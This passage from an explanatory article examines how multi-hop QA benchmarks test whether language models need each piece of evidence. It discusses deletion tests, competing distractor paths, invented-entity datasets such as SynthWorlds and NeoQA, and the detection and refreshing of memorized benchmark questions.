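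Even when the models could not answer from recall, about 42% of the deletions left a correct answer correct. The models could presumably work out many of these answers by elimination, as in the Cold War example. The competing paths remove most of that opportunity and raise the share of deletions that make a correct answer wrong by another 27 to 33 percentage points.

The older models did far worse once competing paths were present. GPT-4o's score fell from 71.2% on the original 73 questions to 16.4% on the fully rebuilt ones. Current models lose much less, so the rebuilt questions may soon be easy for the best models. The rate would still be useful, because a model can answer nearly every question and still fail whenever a piece of evidence is missing.

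### What a rate of 94% can hide

Competing paths can affect the results of deletion tests. Suppose a test deletes the sentence that identifies Evan Hale's son. The text still connects Evan to his nephew, the nephew to *Cedar Pages*, and *Cedar Pages* to West Museum. The model may follow that path and answer West Museum, and the test would count that answer as proof that the model needed the deleted sentence.

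In one sense the model did need the deleted evidence. Without the competing path, it could have reached Harbor Museum by elimination, which a good distractor is supposed to prevent. But a model that never follows a chain could produce the same result. For example, a model might choose whichever path shares the most words with the question. With all the evidence, it picks the son's path, because the nephew's path has one word wrong. After the deletion, the son's path shares fewer words with the question, so the nephew's path may now match best and the answer changes. This model's answers would change at the same rate as those of a model that reasons through every step.

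It's also unclear how often a competing path is still complete when this happens. On the MuSiQue version, a deletion removes an entire paragraph, which may also contain part of a competing path. Tao and colleagues state that no competing path is certain to survive. Some deletions therefore leave a complete path to a wrong answer, while others do not. These paths do mislead models: with all the evidence present, 64% to 70% of the models' wrong answers on the rebuilt MuSiQue questions were exactly the end of a competing path. Builders could count such answers again after each deletion, or delete the competing paths along with the gold evidence and check whether models return to the right answer.

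The deletions also don't test each premise of a split fact separately, because deleting one paragraph can remove both. A question may therefore count as fully necessary even if one of its two premises would have been enough to answer it.

Invented entities make the questions less natural. In the MuSiQue version, sentences about Evan Hale are inserted into passages about real people. A model that notices this can focus on the inserted sentences and ignore the rest, although it still has to choose between the true and competing paths, which are both inserted. Planned chains with one clear answer are also unlike most of the questions people ask. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the rate measures only whether the model still gives its answer after a hop is deleted, not whether it used that hop internally.

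### Keeping recall out in other ways

Invented names also let researchers measure how much a model gains from memory. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two versions of the same small world from Wikidata facts, each with about 6,300 documents. One version uses real names and the other invented names of the same type. The renaming is consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. They composed 1,200 multi-hop questions, with the same structure in both worlds.

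Without documents, the models scored about 20 F1 on the questions with real names and close to 0 on those with invented names. When given the gold documents and some distractors, they did equally well on both, or slightly better with the invented names. This agrees with REALHOP, where renaming lowered current models' scores only slightly.

Memory did matter when the models had to find the documents themselves. After a single search, real names gave a larger advantage than they did without documents, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini. Alternating between searching and reasoning reduced this advantage by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but didn't eliminate it. The search found fewer gold documents when the names were invented. Scores on a benchmark that includes searching may therefore overstate how well a system would do on unfamiliar documents.

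NeoQA uses news articles about events that never happened, such as the launch of a health app by a fictional institute. A question might ask how much time passed between two events reported in different articles. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) reports that small open models scored between 63% and 72% when given only the two articles needed to answer each question. Without the articles, most models chose "Unanswerable" and scored 0%.

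Real documents newer than a model's training data serve the same purpose, but only until developers train the next model on them. Fictional documents can also end up in training data once their builders publish them. Renaming takes less work to repeat than writing new questions, since the program behind *SynthWorlds* can generate another set of names whenever the old set leaks.

Closed-book screening, in which builders drop the questions that a model can answer without documents, becomes less effective as models learn more. MuSiQue's builders screened the first steps of their questions this way in 2021, but Gu and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B now scores over 26 F1 on MuSiQue without documents. The results of screening also depend on how the prompt treats guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 0.2% of two-hop MuSiQue questions right without documents, and concluded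 that the models they tested were relying on the text and not on memory. Fang and colleagues measured 7% for the same model. The most likely reason for the difference is that most models in Zhang's test answered "Unanswerable", which hides anything they could have recalled.

Fang and colleagues propose refreshing old questions instead of replacing them. They flag a question as leaked if a model answers it without the documents, fails on a paraphrase of it, or still gives the original answer after the question is changed to contradict it. A language model rewrites the key passage to support a different answer, such as Mars instead of Dubai. They flagged 61% of MuSiQue, 71% of HotpotQA and 81% of 2WikiMultihopQA. These shares probably overstate memorization, since a model can fail on a paraphrase for other reasons. On the refreshed version of HotpotQA, DeepSeek-V3's score fell by 30%.

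A drop like this mixes two effects, because the model can no longer benefit from its memory and also has to accept a text that contradicts what it remembers. Fang and colleagues generated several false versions of each passage and kept the one they judged to contradict the model's knowledge most. Scores fell less when they used random false answers instead. *CofCA*, a 2025 benchmark with counterfactually rewritten passages, mixes the same two effects. GPT-4 scored 62.8 F1 on it, against 82.3 on benchmarks based on ordinary Wikipedia text.

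A model has no earlier belief about an invented person such as Evan Hale, so nothing it remembers conflicts with the text. An invented name is therefore better for testing how well a model connects evidence, because a false statement about Dubai also tests whether the model will believe what it reads. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) combines counterfactual entities with false chains that branch off at different hops, and reports that models do substantially worse than on standard collections. A lower score alone doesn't show that a model needed every hop, so CRiT-QA would also have to pass the deletion test.
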